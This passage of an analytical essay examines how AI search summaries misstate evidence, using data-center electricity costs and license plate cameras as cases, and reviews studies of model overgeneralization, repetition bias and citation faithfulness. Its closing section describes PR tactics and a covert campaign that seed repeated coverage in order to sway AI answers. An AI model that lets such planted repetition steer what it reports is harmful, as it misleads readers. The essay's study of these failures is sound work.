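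Each of these passages gives the top of the range without the bottom. A careful reader can see that they describe future bills. But an AI system may work from an extract about this long, and it only has to drop "by 2040" and change the tense to produce "Data centers have added up to $37 a month to bills in Virginia."

The price increases observed by then were much smaller. Axios reported that Virginia's average residential price rose about 3% in the year to May 2025, from 14.95 to 15.41 cents per kilowatt-hour. That increase, from all causes, adds $4.60 a month to a bill for 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and it was less than half the national percentage increase. E3 (2026), the consulting firm whose grid model JLARC had used, estimated for the data center developer CloudHQ that past data center growth had saved a typical Dominion household about $2 a month in 2023. Both this estimate and the forecast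 can be true, because the forecast assumes a great deal of new construction.

In a December 2025 letter to technology companies, three U.S. senators cited an estimate that electricity bills would rise by up to 25% in states like Virginia. Rinehart (2026), in *Data Centers Make Easy Targets For Rising Energy Bills*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, traced the number through a *New York Times* article to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Their model assumes that more than 25 gigawatts of aging coal plants keep running, largely to serve data centers. Rinehart found that assumption hard to believe and compared the estimate with the JLARC study's range of 7% to 25% for 2030. The two forecasts appear to confirm each other at 25% only if the reader relies on JLARC's least achievable scenarios.

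The 25% also applies to only part of what households pay. JLARC's $23 increase for 2030 is about 25% of the $90 that households paid for generation and transmission. According to E3, Dominion's full residential rate in 2023 was 13.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $134 for the same home, and $23 is about 17% of that.

### One quantity becomes another

In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren posted that electricity bills for people living near a large data center had risen by as much as 267% in five years. *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, a PolitiFact fact-check (McCullough, 2026), rated this Mostly False. The number came from a Bloomberg analysis of wholesale prices, which utilities pay to power producers. Bloomberg found that these prices rose by as much as 267% between April 2020 and April 2025 at some pricing points on the grid near data centers.

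Bloomberg's finding is about wholesale prices, not household bills, and nothing in the fact-check suggests that it is wrong. Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, told PolitiFact that wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a bill, which is 30% to 50% of the total. If a $100 bill included $40 of supply costs, and the utility bought all its power at the node with the largest price increase and passed on the full increase, the bill would rise by about $107, or 107%. A real utility buys power at many nodes, often under contracts it signed years earlier, so the true figure would be much lower. The average U.S. residential price rose 42% over five years. In Washington, D.C., where the increase was among the largest, it rose 94%.

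The number also changes meaning in a less obvious way, from a price rise near data centers to a price rise caused by them. A before-and-after change can't show that data centers caused the rise, and April 2020 was a month of pandemic shutdowns and unusually low demand for power.

Warren's office defended the claim by pointing to stories from CBS News and *Fortune* that also described the 267% as an increase in consumer bills. Those stories date from April and May 2026, but Warren and other senators had already used the figure in a December 2025 letter that cited Bloomberg. The stories add no independent support, because they and the letter relied on the same analysis. By June 2026, a search on the subject could easily have returned more pages with the wrong version than with the right one.

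McCullough noted that Warren had a point despite the flawed number. The independent monitor of the PJM wholesale market calculated that current and expected data center demand had added $9.3 billion, or 174%, to one year's capacity costs, which are payments to power plants for being available when needed. A summary could report that increase accurately or turn the 174% into another misleading claim about household bills.

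### Claims that don't match their citations

AI systems make errors like this even when they have the source text. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches on Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

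The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted one of them, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The 11% total is probably too high. Xu and colleagues did not read pages on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar sites. If those pages backed every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some overviews also gave live weather readings that had changed by the time the researchers saved the page. But the checking was lenient in places, counting a claim as supported if a page backed it only in a general way. One claim that passed gave an ending time for the 2026 Oscars, although the only page with that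 time was about the 2025 ceremony. The same leniency could let a result from one year or utility count as support for a claim about another.

About half of the searches were about sports, so the results are only a rough guide to questions about a town's electricity rates. In the politics category, 93.7% of claims were supported, somewhat more than average.

### Claims that a citation check passes

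Xu and colleagues tested whether a claim matches the page it cites, not whether the page is right, so their test misses the kind of error that most of this section covers. Suppose an AI summary contains the sentence "Electricity bills near data centers have risen by as much as 267%" with a link to one of the news stories with that mistake. The sentence matches the page exactly, so it would get the best possible mark. The check would detect a conflict only if the summary also cited a page with the correct version.

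Choosing more reputable websites would not help much either. AI Overviews already cite websites that are, on average, more credible than the full first page of search results, although the top three links do slightly better. Xu and colleagues also report that how accurately overviews reflect their sources is largely independent of the quality of those sources. CBS News and *Fortune* would do well on most ratings of news outlets, but both got this number wrong.

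An error about Flock cameras shows how an AI summary can confidently repeat a claim from a weak source. Flock sells license plate cameras to police departments and private customers, and many towns have argued about them. In summer 2026, people who asked Google how much gold a Flock camera contains got a confident answer of 1 to 5 grams, along with 2 to 23 pounds of copper, although the whole camera weighs about three pounds. *Google's AI Search Reportedly Told Users That Flock Cameras Are a Goldmine* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the idea to a running joke among privacy advocates, who pretended the cameras were worth smashing for scrap.

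TechSpot described the two sources behind the answer. One was an anonymous Substack post that put the scrap value at $150 to $500 per camera and acknowledged that its figures came from "scrap-value discussions". The other was an AI-generated post urging people to tear the cameras apart, from an Instagram account mostly about growing weed. The answer repeated the joke almost word for word, so checking it against the cited pages would probably have shown a match, while checking it against the camera's weight would have exposed the mistake immediately.

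Google corrected the answer after the website Futurism reported it. This was a single incident, and it drew attention because the numbers were ridiculous. A wrong claim that data centers have already added $37 a month to bills sounds plausible, so it could stay in an AI summary for a long time before anyone complained. Such errors can occur without bad intentions, although some people do plant claims for AI systems to find.

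The two kinds of failure call for different checks. Software can compare a sentence with the page it cites, as Xu and colleagues did almost 100,000 times. For a claim that rests on weak coverage, someone has to open the page, find out where its author got the number, and keep following the sources until they reach a measurement or can trace it no further. Tracing the 267% figure takes two steps, from *Fortune* to Bloomberg and from Bloomberg to the wholesale prices. Tracing the ten-times claim takes at least four and leads to an interview.

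### How models weigh sources and evidence

A system could avoid many of these errors if its model gave more weight to better sources and ignored repetition. Experiments suggest that models favor better sources to some degree but are bad at ignoring repetition. In 2024 Wan and colleagues studied how the relevance and style of evidence affect its influence on models' answers. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, point out that this work did not address where the evidence came from. By 2025 Dai and colleagues had found that political bias in choosing sources strongly influences which news articles models cite.

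Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of the source. They gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and asked which value was correct. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The researchers then attributed the tables to different sources, for example one to a government agency and the other to a social media user, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

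Overall, attributing an answer to a government agency helped it most, followed by attributing it to a newspaper, and then to a private individual or social media user. Answers from newspapers with larger circulations also had an advantage. This ranking is a sensible starting point for someone asking about electricity rates, though it would favor a newspaper's accurate report of a guess over a retired engineer's careful calculation.

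Repetition reversed the ranking. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice and the government's table once, all 13 models leaned toward the social media user, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users increased the shift only slightly, to about 34 points. Naming both users above a single copy of the table produced a shift of only about 6 points.

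Under Bayes' rule, a second person's independent check is new evidence, but a second copy of the first person's statement is not. The models did nearly the opposite, responding strongly to the extra copy and only weakly to the extra person. If an AI system retrieves six articles that repeat a press release and one that quotes the study's actual interval, its summary may well follow the press release.

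The researchers tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This helped, but in most cases did not fully restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, it cut the effect of repetition in one small model by almost 80%. Deleting duplicate pages before they reach the model would not require training, but Schuster and colleagues note that this is hard to do in a realistic system and should take the source into account. For example, two neighbors who each report a $15 increase from their own bills may use nearly the same words.

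The 13 models were open-weight, well behind the best systems of late 2026, and had to pick an answer without reasoning first. Newer models may do better, but a test of two much stronger models on real scientific results also found problems. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to 16 results from published biology research and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. The models usually rated the true hypotheses above the false ones, but their probabilities were so far off that overall they scored about as well as answering 50% every time.

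Igoe and colleagues also revealed the results one at a time and measured each one's influence by its likelihood ratio, as in the calculation with the five studies. The models' probabilities tended to move further than the results justified. Small errors like this compound quickly. If a model gives each of five independent studies a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 when the correct ratio is 3 to 1, its combined ratio will be 59,049 to 1 instead of 243 to 1.

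The experiments included results that varied in their relevance to the hypothesis, but not a choice between, for example, a study with a comparison group and a consultant's estimate. In the tests on cancer drugs, all the models except those the researchers had trained for the task gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries, which were only indirectly related to the gene in question. For the resident, the equivalent would be an answer that relies too heavily on a national average.

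## Applying a finding from one place to another

Suppose the AI system finds one good study for the resident's question. A 20-megawatt data center opened in 2014 in a town with a city-owned utility, and over the next five years household bills there fell by about 90 cents a month compared with bills in similar towns. Her own council is voting on a 500-megawatt campus, and her power comes from a shareholder-owned company. The study is evidence about the other town, and applying it to hers requires further assumptions that the study didn't test.

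The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, separates three claims that people often confuse: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. Her main example is a child nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which fed young children and taught their mothers about food. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited nutrition programs with half to three-quarters of the decline. Bangladesh later copied the program. After six years, malnutrition was as common in areas with the program as in areas without it, although caregivers had learned much of what it taught.

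Some families gave the child the program's food instead of the usual meal, and gave that meal to someone else. Many mothers also didn't control what their children ate, because men did the shopping and a mother-in-law often ran the kitchen. The Indian result was sound, but it depended on facts about Indian households that nobody had listed as conditions.

### The premises, one at a time

The argument from the older data center to the new campus looks like this when written out:

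1. The original result is sound: the data center did lower bills in the other town.
2. The campus would affect bills through the same mechanism.
3. The conditions that the mechanism depends on are alike in both places.
4. The projects are comparable in size and period.
5. So the campus will lower bills here too.

Only the first premise is about the quality of the study. Evidence from a single town is weak support for it, since a cheap new gas contract in 2015 could have caused the same drop, but we can accept it for now.

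The data center in the other town probably affected bills through cost sharing. It bought power that the utility could already supply and helped pay for the utility's poles and wires. A very large project can also raise bills by pushing up the wholesale price of power. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced Texas projects that would draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, they add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential costs, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. A city utility that generates most of its own power would largely avoid the wholesale increase.

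Cartwright uses a simple equation to show why conditions matter:

Y = a + bX + W

Here Y is the outcome, X is the policy, W is the contribution of other causes, and a is a starting level. The term b stands for all the supporting factors that have to be in place for X to have its effect, so it can vary. An ideal randomized trial measures the average of b multiplied by the change in X. Unless each combination of supporting factors is as common in a new place as it was in the trial, the trial's average will match the effect there only by chance.

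For electricity bills, b includes spare capacity, the terms of the data center's contract and the rules for dividing costs. In the Texas model, letting developers build new gas plants near the data centers cuts the increase from 1.64 cents to 0.92, while leaving the data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs raises it to 1.87. Depending on these choices, the same projects cost that household about $9 to $19 a month. These are modeled costs, not observed bills, and they come from one state's market.

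Even at a single utility, a data center's size can reverse its effect on prices. The hypothetical utility from earlier spends $1 billion a year to sell 10 billion kilowatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents each. Suppose it can supply another 500 million kilowatt-hours from existing equipment at 5 cents each, and anything beyond that needs new plants and lines and costs 20 cents. A 20-megawatt data center running all year uses about 175 million kilowatt-hours. Adding it lowers the average price to 9.91 cents, which saves a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month 86 cents a month.

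A 500-megawatt campus uses 4.38 billion kilowatt-hours, nearly nine times the spare supply. The average price rises to about 12.5 cents, and if everyone pays the average, the same home pays $25 more a month. Someone who multiplied the small project's effect by 25 would have predicted a saving of $21.50.

The period a study covers matters because both the projects and the rules have changed. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that a Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in rates after a county's first data center arrived. It adds that estimating the effect of today's large clusters will take more work on regional differences and on how rates change over time. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* concludes that future prices will depend heavily on how well new policies for large customers are carried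 out, and a study of a data center from 2014 can't have observed those policies.

### How a summary widens a finding

"Data centers lower household electricity bills" leaves out all of these premises. A summary can get from the imagined study to this claim in small steps. Dropping the number and the town turns a result about one place into an unquantified statement about data centers as a category, which linguists call a generic. Changing "fell" to "fall" turns a past event into a general pattern. The summary may then turn the description into advice, such as "Towns worried about rates should welcome data centers."

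In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for these three changes in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two coders classified each text's conclusion as restricted or generalized. A third, who didn't know where the summaries came from, checked 100 texts and mostly agreed with them.

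One trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on specified treatments. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this result as "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease, omitting the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. When the models were simply asked to summarize them, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries had one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. Peters and Chin-Yee counted the excess over the originals as overgeneralization, which gives rates of 26%, 45% and 69%. A prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised these rates to 67%, 60% and 73%. Across the models and prompts tested, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as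 high with this prompt as with the simple one (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The interval is wide, and this was only one way of asking for accuracy. With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 11% to 4%, and none of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, with an interval from 3.06 to 7.70. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. If 40% of the human summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, slightly less than twice as many.

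### Objections and newer models

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that this coding measures wording. The present tense in "statins reduce heart attacks" doesn't mislead anybody. An abstract is the most cautious part of a paper, so nearly any summary that tries to explain what a result means will go beyond it. The discussion sections of the same papers often go further than the models did. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified, and some surely were.

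The objection is weaker when evidence is thin. Dozens of trials in many countries support the sentence about statins, so little is lost by leaving out the details, but with one study of one town, the details are most of what anyone knows. The expert summaries also weaken the objection somewhat, because they had to be short and useful too, yet they didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. But experts writing for doctors are a high standard for comparison, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

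Grawitch also tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's paper, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same generalizations did not reliably appear. He treats this as an anecdote, but it is a good reason not to treat a result about ten models as a fact about AI in general. Researchers often make that mistake. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which covers 18,565 abstracts, reports that the odds of an abstract about testing language models making a claim about the whole class have risen by 23% with each year of publication.

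A larger test suggests that the problem has continued in 2026 models. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had seven systems write long research reports, then used a language model to score each main conclusion against the documents it cited. One recurring fault was "scope expansion", in which a report presents a result from one setup as if it applied more widely. The scoring model flagged 23% to 32% of conclusions from two GPT-5.6 models as materially stronger or broader than the evidence, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. In a sample of 73 conclusions, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the flags, so the true shares may be lower. Long reports on research topics are also not very similar to a four-sentence summary of a council vote.

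The most useful result suggests that models overstate conclusions partly because they cite pages they have not opened. One GPT-5.6 model had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. They otherwise worked from search extracts, which often leave out the limits on a finding. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and instructions on matching claims to evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for the GPT model and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced overstatement nearly as much. That may help explain why asking for accuracy can help less than expected, though Peters and Chin-Yee's models did have the full text.

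### How readers take a general statement

A claim stated too broadly would do less harm if readers interpreted it more narrowly. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In the study, 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Each conclusion was written as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

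Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics as applying less widely than laypeople did, by about 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively. So a researcher may write "data centers raise rates" and mean the 42 utilities in her sample, while a resident takes the statement to cover his own utility. The two models rated generics as 0.25 and 0.5 points broader than laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5 rated them a point more credible. These ratings don't show what a model believes, if it believes anything, but they are consistent with how often it chooses generics. When asked which wording best reports a solid result, 6% of the human participants picked the generic, while ChatGPT-5 picked it in 52% of its responses.

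Narrower wording doesn't have to make a conclusion sound weaker. Across all groups, people and models rated past-tense conclusions as less general than generic statements but slightly more credible, while they rated hedged conclusions as somewhat less credible.

### When results differ between places

Avoiding generics doesn't settle whether a finding applies in a new town. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on that judgment, using 415 pairs of published results from studies that examined the same or a comparable relationship in different settings. In one pair, the first study is a field experiment on insurance subsidies in Jiangxi, China, and the second covers a subsidized American insurance exchange. Each model saw the first result and a description of the second setting, then predicted whether the second study reported an increase, a decrease, no significant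 effect or a mixed result.

In the 124 pairs where the two results differed, the models were right 56% of the time when they were given only the description of the second setting, and 44% when they were also given the finding from elsewhere. An unrelated finding lowered accuracy only to 52%, so most of the drop came from relying on the related one. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still got 81% of these pairs right, and newer models may do better. The task is hard for people too. Three economists who tried a small set of questions got 47% of such cases right, compared with 36% for the commercial models on the same questions.

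The models did worst when a study had found no significant effect, predicting this result correctly only 19% of the time across the benchmark's tasks. Several of the best estimates for household electricity bills also show no significant effect, and a model biased toward predicting effects will tend to report an increase or a decrease.

### When expectation fills the gap

Without a local finding, a model has to rely on what usually happens, or on what people think usually happens. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested four models on 40 well-known policy evaluations, some with surprising results. For example, when daycare centers began fining parents for late pickup, more parents came late. Each model answered each case ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 answers.

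On questions that asked for the direction of an effect, the models were right about as often when the result was counter-intuitive (69%) as when it was obvious (68%). Asking a model to think step by step raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on the obvious cases but by only 14 on the counter-intuitive ones. Accuracy also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the counter-intuitive answers right, while the older GPT-4.1 got only 43%.

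The evidence here is itself thin. Only eight of the counter-intuitive cases required a direction as the answer, and the three people who checked the labels agreed only moderately on what counts as counter-intuitive. The cases were also famous enough that the models had probably read about them. No one has published the result for the resident's campus, so a model can't recall it and may rely more on what it expects.

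In a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans reported by Fortune (2026), more than two-thirds thought electricity prices would rise if a data center were built in their area. They may be right about a given project, but a model trained on what people write could give the same answer just because many people expect it, and asking the model again would not expose the problem. In He's test, taking the majority of ten answers raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 72%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake. A prompt that mentioned a made-up consensus of analysts that the policy had no effect cut accuracy on those cases from 70% to 42%. Coverage that repeats one expectation could have a similar influence.

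### The case for extrapolating anyway

An AI system should still be willing to apply findings beyond the place they came from. Every forecast about a project that doesn't exist yet is an extrapolation, and the council will vote whether or not anyone makes a careful one. Findings from elsewhere also have some predictive value. In Lee and colleagues' pairs of studies, copying the first study's result would have correctly predicted the second's 70% of the time, though the pairs were chosen to be comparable and the test ignored the size of the effect.

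How widely a finding applies depends on what it is about. Cartwright (2011) points out that one good experiment on the charge of an electron is enough for all electrons, while the color of birds generalizes only sometimes and causal claims are "dicey". In a later paper, she adds that evidence from one setting can apply to another that looks nothing like it if the two share a deeper principle. For example, Galileo studied gravity with balls on a ramp, and a century later Euler could use the same constant to calculate the path of a cannonball.

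Researchers who study this formally use the term "transportability" for applying a finding to a different population. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) explains that a result of "not transportable" means only that no exact formula exists for the effect in the new place. A less exact answer may still be possible, such as a range or a direction that holds under stated assumptions.

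The resident can learn almost nothing about a campus 25 times as large from the 2014 data center's saving of 90 cents a month. But the saving probably occurred because the data center cost less to serve than the utility's existing average, and she can check whether the same would be true of the campus at her own utility. An AI summary can state that test with confidence and add that a campus that needs new power plants may fail it.

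## Interested sources and false balance

Most of the people who could tell the resident what the campus would cost to serve have something to gain from their answer. The developer wants a permit, the utility's shareholders profit from what it builds, and the group fighting the project wants the council to vote no. An interested source is one that gains if the reader believes a particular answer. Such sources write much of what an AI system finds about a local dispute, so the system has to decide how much to trust each one and how much space to give it.

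### Three meanings of "contested"

People call a question contested in three situations. Sometimes the studies disagree, as when EPRI's researchers estimated that data centers lowered household rates and the MIT paper estimated that they raised them. Sometimes the parties disagree, which they would probably do whatever the evidence was, so readers can infer little about the evidence from their disagreement. And sometimes people accept the same figures but want different outcomes, like the retiree and the parent of three.

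"The effect on bills is debated" could mean that studies conflict, in which case the reader needs to know how and why. It could also mean that only the interested parties disagree, and then the reader needs to know what evidence each has, if any. Or people may disagree about what they want, in which case a summary can only set out what each choice involves.

### How much to discount an interested source

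Suppose a company that sells license plate cameras has crime figures from 50 customer towns. Each town has a 10% chance of a large drop in car theft if the cameras do nothing, and a 30% chance if they work.

If the chance of a large drop in any one town is 30% when the cameras work and 10% when they do nothing, a researcher who picks one town in advance and finds a large drop has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The company can instead look at all 50 towns and publish the best result. The chance that at least one town had a large drop is 99.5% if the cameras do nothing (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) and practically 100% if they work. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.005, so the published figure is almost worthless as evidence, even if it is accurate.

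The discount accounts for the company's choice of which results to publish, so it shrinks if the company publishes all 50 or gives the records to someone who will publish them whatever the results. A source can deserve extra trust when it reports something that hurts its own case. For example, a vendor's admission that arrests were rising before its cameras were installed deserves more trust than the same remark from a critic.

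Discounting a claim normally means giving it less weight, or none, not counting it as evidence for the opposite. The company's results from its best town are not evidence that the cameras fail, although people who distrust the company may treat them that way.

### License plate cameras and crime

Automated license plate readers photograph passing cars and check the plates against lists of wanted vehicles. Flock Safety is the largest U.S. vendor, and its *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) puts the number of crimes solved with its technology at over 700,000 a year. According to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*, Flock employees did the study and two academics oversaw it. One of the academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later said he would have done things "much differently". He had found police departments'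 records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

Flock Safety claimed more recently, in *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026), that its technology assisted in 20% of the cases that police in its customers' areas cleared, or solved. The figure comes from a survey in which 307 agencies estimated the share themselves. Flock weighted the answers using FBI crime data, which gives large departments their proper influence but can't make the individual estimates more accurate.

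The new figure is a share of solved cases rather than of reported crimes, so it does not show that the old one has doubled. Flock notes that most reported crimes go unsolved, which means 20% of solved cases is less than 10% of reported crimes. "Assisted" is also a loose standard. If a victim names the thief and an officer then looks up the thief's car, the case counts as assisted even though police would have solved it without the cameras.

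Police departments and city halls also have an interest, since they asked for the cameras and have to defend the cost. Police in Eugene, Oregon, reported that they recovered stolen vehicles 30% faster with plate readers, in an average of 15.3 hours, compared with nearly 50 hours in 2024 (Right Now Oregon, 2025). Those hours work out to a reduction of about 69%. Perhaps someone confused taking 30% *of* the time with taking 30% *less* time. A recent average can also be too low because it leaves out cars that are still missing.

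San Francisco's mayor announced that arrests made with the first 100 plate readers were helping to sustain a 33% drop in property crime (City of San Francisco figures for the previous year). The venture capital firm a16z, which Fortune lists among Flock's backers, credited the city's turnaround to "a little investment in its tech stack". But the city had earlier announced that car break-ins were already falling, when the police chief still said he hoped to add plate readers.

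*Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), from the local advocacy group GrowSF, dates the sharp decline to September 2023, when the city began a campaign against organized theft crews. It also reports that thefts from vehicles fell 78% in San Francisco from 2022 to 2025 and 37% statewide. If the statewide trend explains 37 of those 78 percentage points, the other 41 are the combined effect of the campaign, the cameras and all other local factors.

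Critics misuse raw trends too. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* treats Atlanta's falling share of solved cases as evidence against the cameras. But there is no comparison group, so nobody knows whether that share would have fallen further without the cameras.

### What the independent studies found

The two randomized experiments on plate readers are more than a decade old and tested readers mounted on patrol cars. Neither found that the readers deterred theft, although the readers in the Mesa, Arizona, experiment produced more matches with wanted vehicles than checking plates by hand did, according to *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*.

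Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reviews later studies, which had weaker designs and mixed results. In Buffalo, a before-and-after count showed less violent crime at camera-equipped roadblocks, but an analysis that adjusted for the seasons showed more. In Charlotte, clearance rates for car thefts and robberies improved, but the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once researchers accounted for differences between cases. Atlantic City had fewer shootings and car thefts after its camera network expanded, but it had started another crime program the same month. The foundation has a side in this dispute because it wants police to get warrants for plate searches. Its review is more credible because it points out that the Atlantic City results were better than a defender of the cameras had claimed.

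Another evaluation may have gone unreported. The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* had commitments from 93 agencies in 27 states. Its project page marks the work as completed in June 2024 but lists no publications. Unpublished evaluations can skew the evidence much as a vendor's choice of towns does, though these results may have appeared elsewhere, and a project can stall because the data are poor.

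The best evidence on fixed cameras is a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams. They used Flock's installation records to find when 216 police agencies switched on their first cameras, then compared crime there with crime in places where the police had none. *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* (West 2026) puts the number of comparison agencies at 3,108, while Mourtgos and Adams mention 1,800 of similar size in City Journal. The table shows the main results and the problems that West, who works for the Institute for Justice, identifies from the paper's tables.

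| Outcome in the first year | Estimate | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | 11% lower | Already falling, relative to other agencies, in the four months before the cameras |
| Vehicle thefts relative to other property crime | 5.2% lower | Trends beforehand were fairly similar |
| Arrest rate for vehicle theft | 15.9% higher | The rise began three months before the cameras |
| Recovery time for vehicles that police recovered | 0.28 days shorter | No overall improvement across all stolen vehicles |

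The early changes matter because this method assumes that thefts would have followed the same trend in both groups of agencies without the cameras. A department may buy cameras during a wider push against car theft, and that push could explain the whole result. Or it may buy them after an unusually bad year, when thefts would probably have dropped anyway.

The 5.2% estimate is therefore the more believable of the two for theft, and West concedes that one could see it as credible evidence of an effect. But it would still include the effect of a police campaign aimed only at car thieves. On this evidence, the cameras probably reduce car theft a little, though a second good study could easily change that conclusion.

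The arrest figure also makes Flock's 20% look high. Even if the cameras caused the entire 15.9% rise, they would account for only about 14% of vehicle theft arrests (15.9 divided by 115.9), and vehicle theft is where they ought to help most. The study covers only the first year, when many networks were small, but much of the gap probably arises because Flock counts every case where police used a camera, including those they could have solved without one.

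An AI system could retrieve opposite headlines about this paper. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026) says vehicle thefts fell 11% after the cameras went live. Reason's *The shaky evidence that Flock cameras reduce crime rates* (2026) stresses that the paper did not show a causal effect. Flock mentions that arrests had been rising beforehand but leaves out the lack of improvement across all stolen vehicles. A summary that cited both pages and called the research divided would be wrong, because both pages describe the same paper.

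### Why funding alone doesn't refute a study

Flock Safety says that it supplied the installation data but did not fund the study or shape its results. Even if it had funded the whole study, the estimates would have the same strengths and the same problem with earlier trends. A funder's interest is a reason to check which outcomes the researchers chose, which places they dropped and whether they published everything, but it isn't proof that they made a mistake.

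The same applies to EPRI's work for utilities and to West, whose employer campaigns for limits on plate readers. West's main objection is based on monthly estimates that the researchers themselves published, so a reader can check it without trusting him.

A source's interest matters most when its claims can't be checked. Nobody outside a police department can examine how its staff arrived at "about 20%" on a vendor's survey, so the reader has to rely on the staff's judgment and the vendor's. Control over data can also matter. If a company gave its records only to researchers it expected to be friendly, that would be another form of selection, and funding disclosures wouldn't reveal it. Nothing suggests that this happened with the 2026 paper, and Flock publicly invites other researchers to get in touch.

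### Attempts to shape what AI systems say

Companies have long tried to influence newspapers and search rankings, and some now pay for help influencing AI answers. In 2026, the public relations firm 5W published an index of how prominently 25 companies appear when people ask AI systems who is powering AI. Microsoft scored 92 out of 100 and Google scored 87. The firm also sells custom audits to companies that want to know their own score.

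The firm advises clients to build a story around one memorable deal, place it in outlets that AI systems cite, and do so before a crisis. It says that press releases work best in Google's AI Overviews and trade publications work best in Perplexity, an AI search engine. It expects AI answers to matter locally too, because the people asking include citizens "reading about a new data center in their county".

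5W is also an interested source, because it profits if companies believe they need this work. It describes its scores as directional estimates rather than the results of logged queries, so they are poor evidence that its methods succeed. But the approach is plausible, because it adds coverage without adding findings, and Schuster and colleagues found that models give too much weight to repeated claims.

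Covert campaigns also produce material that an AI system might retrieve. In June 2026 OpenAI reported banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and make images about data centers raising household electricity costs. Accounts on X posted this material alongside links to legitimate news stories about power auctions. OpenAI describes an attempt to influence people on social media, not to change AI answers.

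The posts seem to have had little effect. OpenAI found no evidence that they meaningfully reached anyone outside the network, according to Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn't Create America's Data-Center Revolt* (2026). The same article cites a national survey in which opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% in March to 61% in June and July, a larger increase than a few fake accounts would explain.

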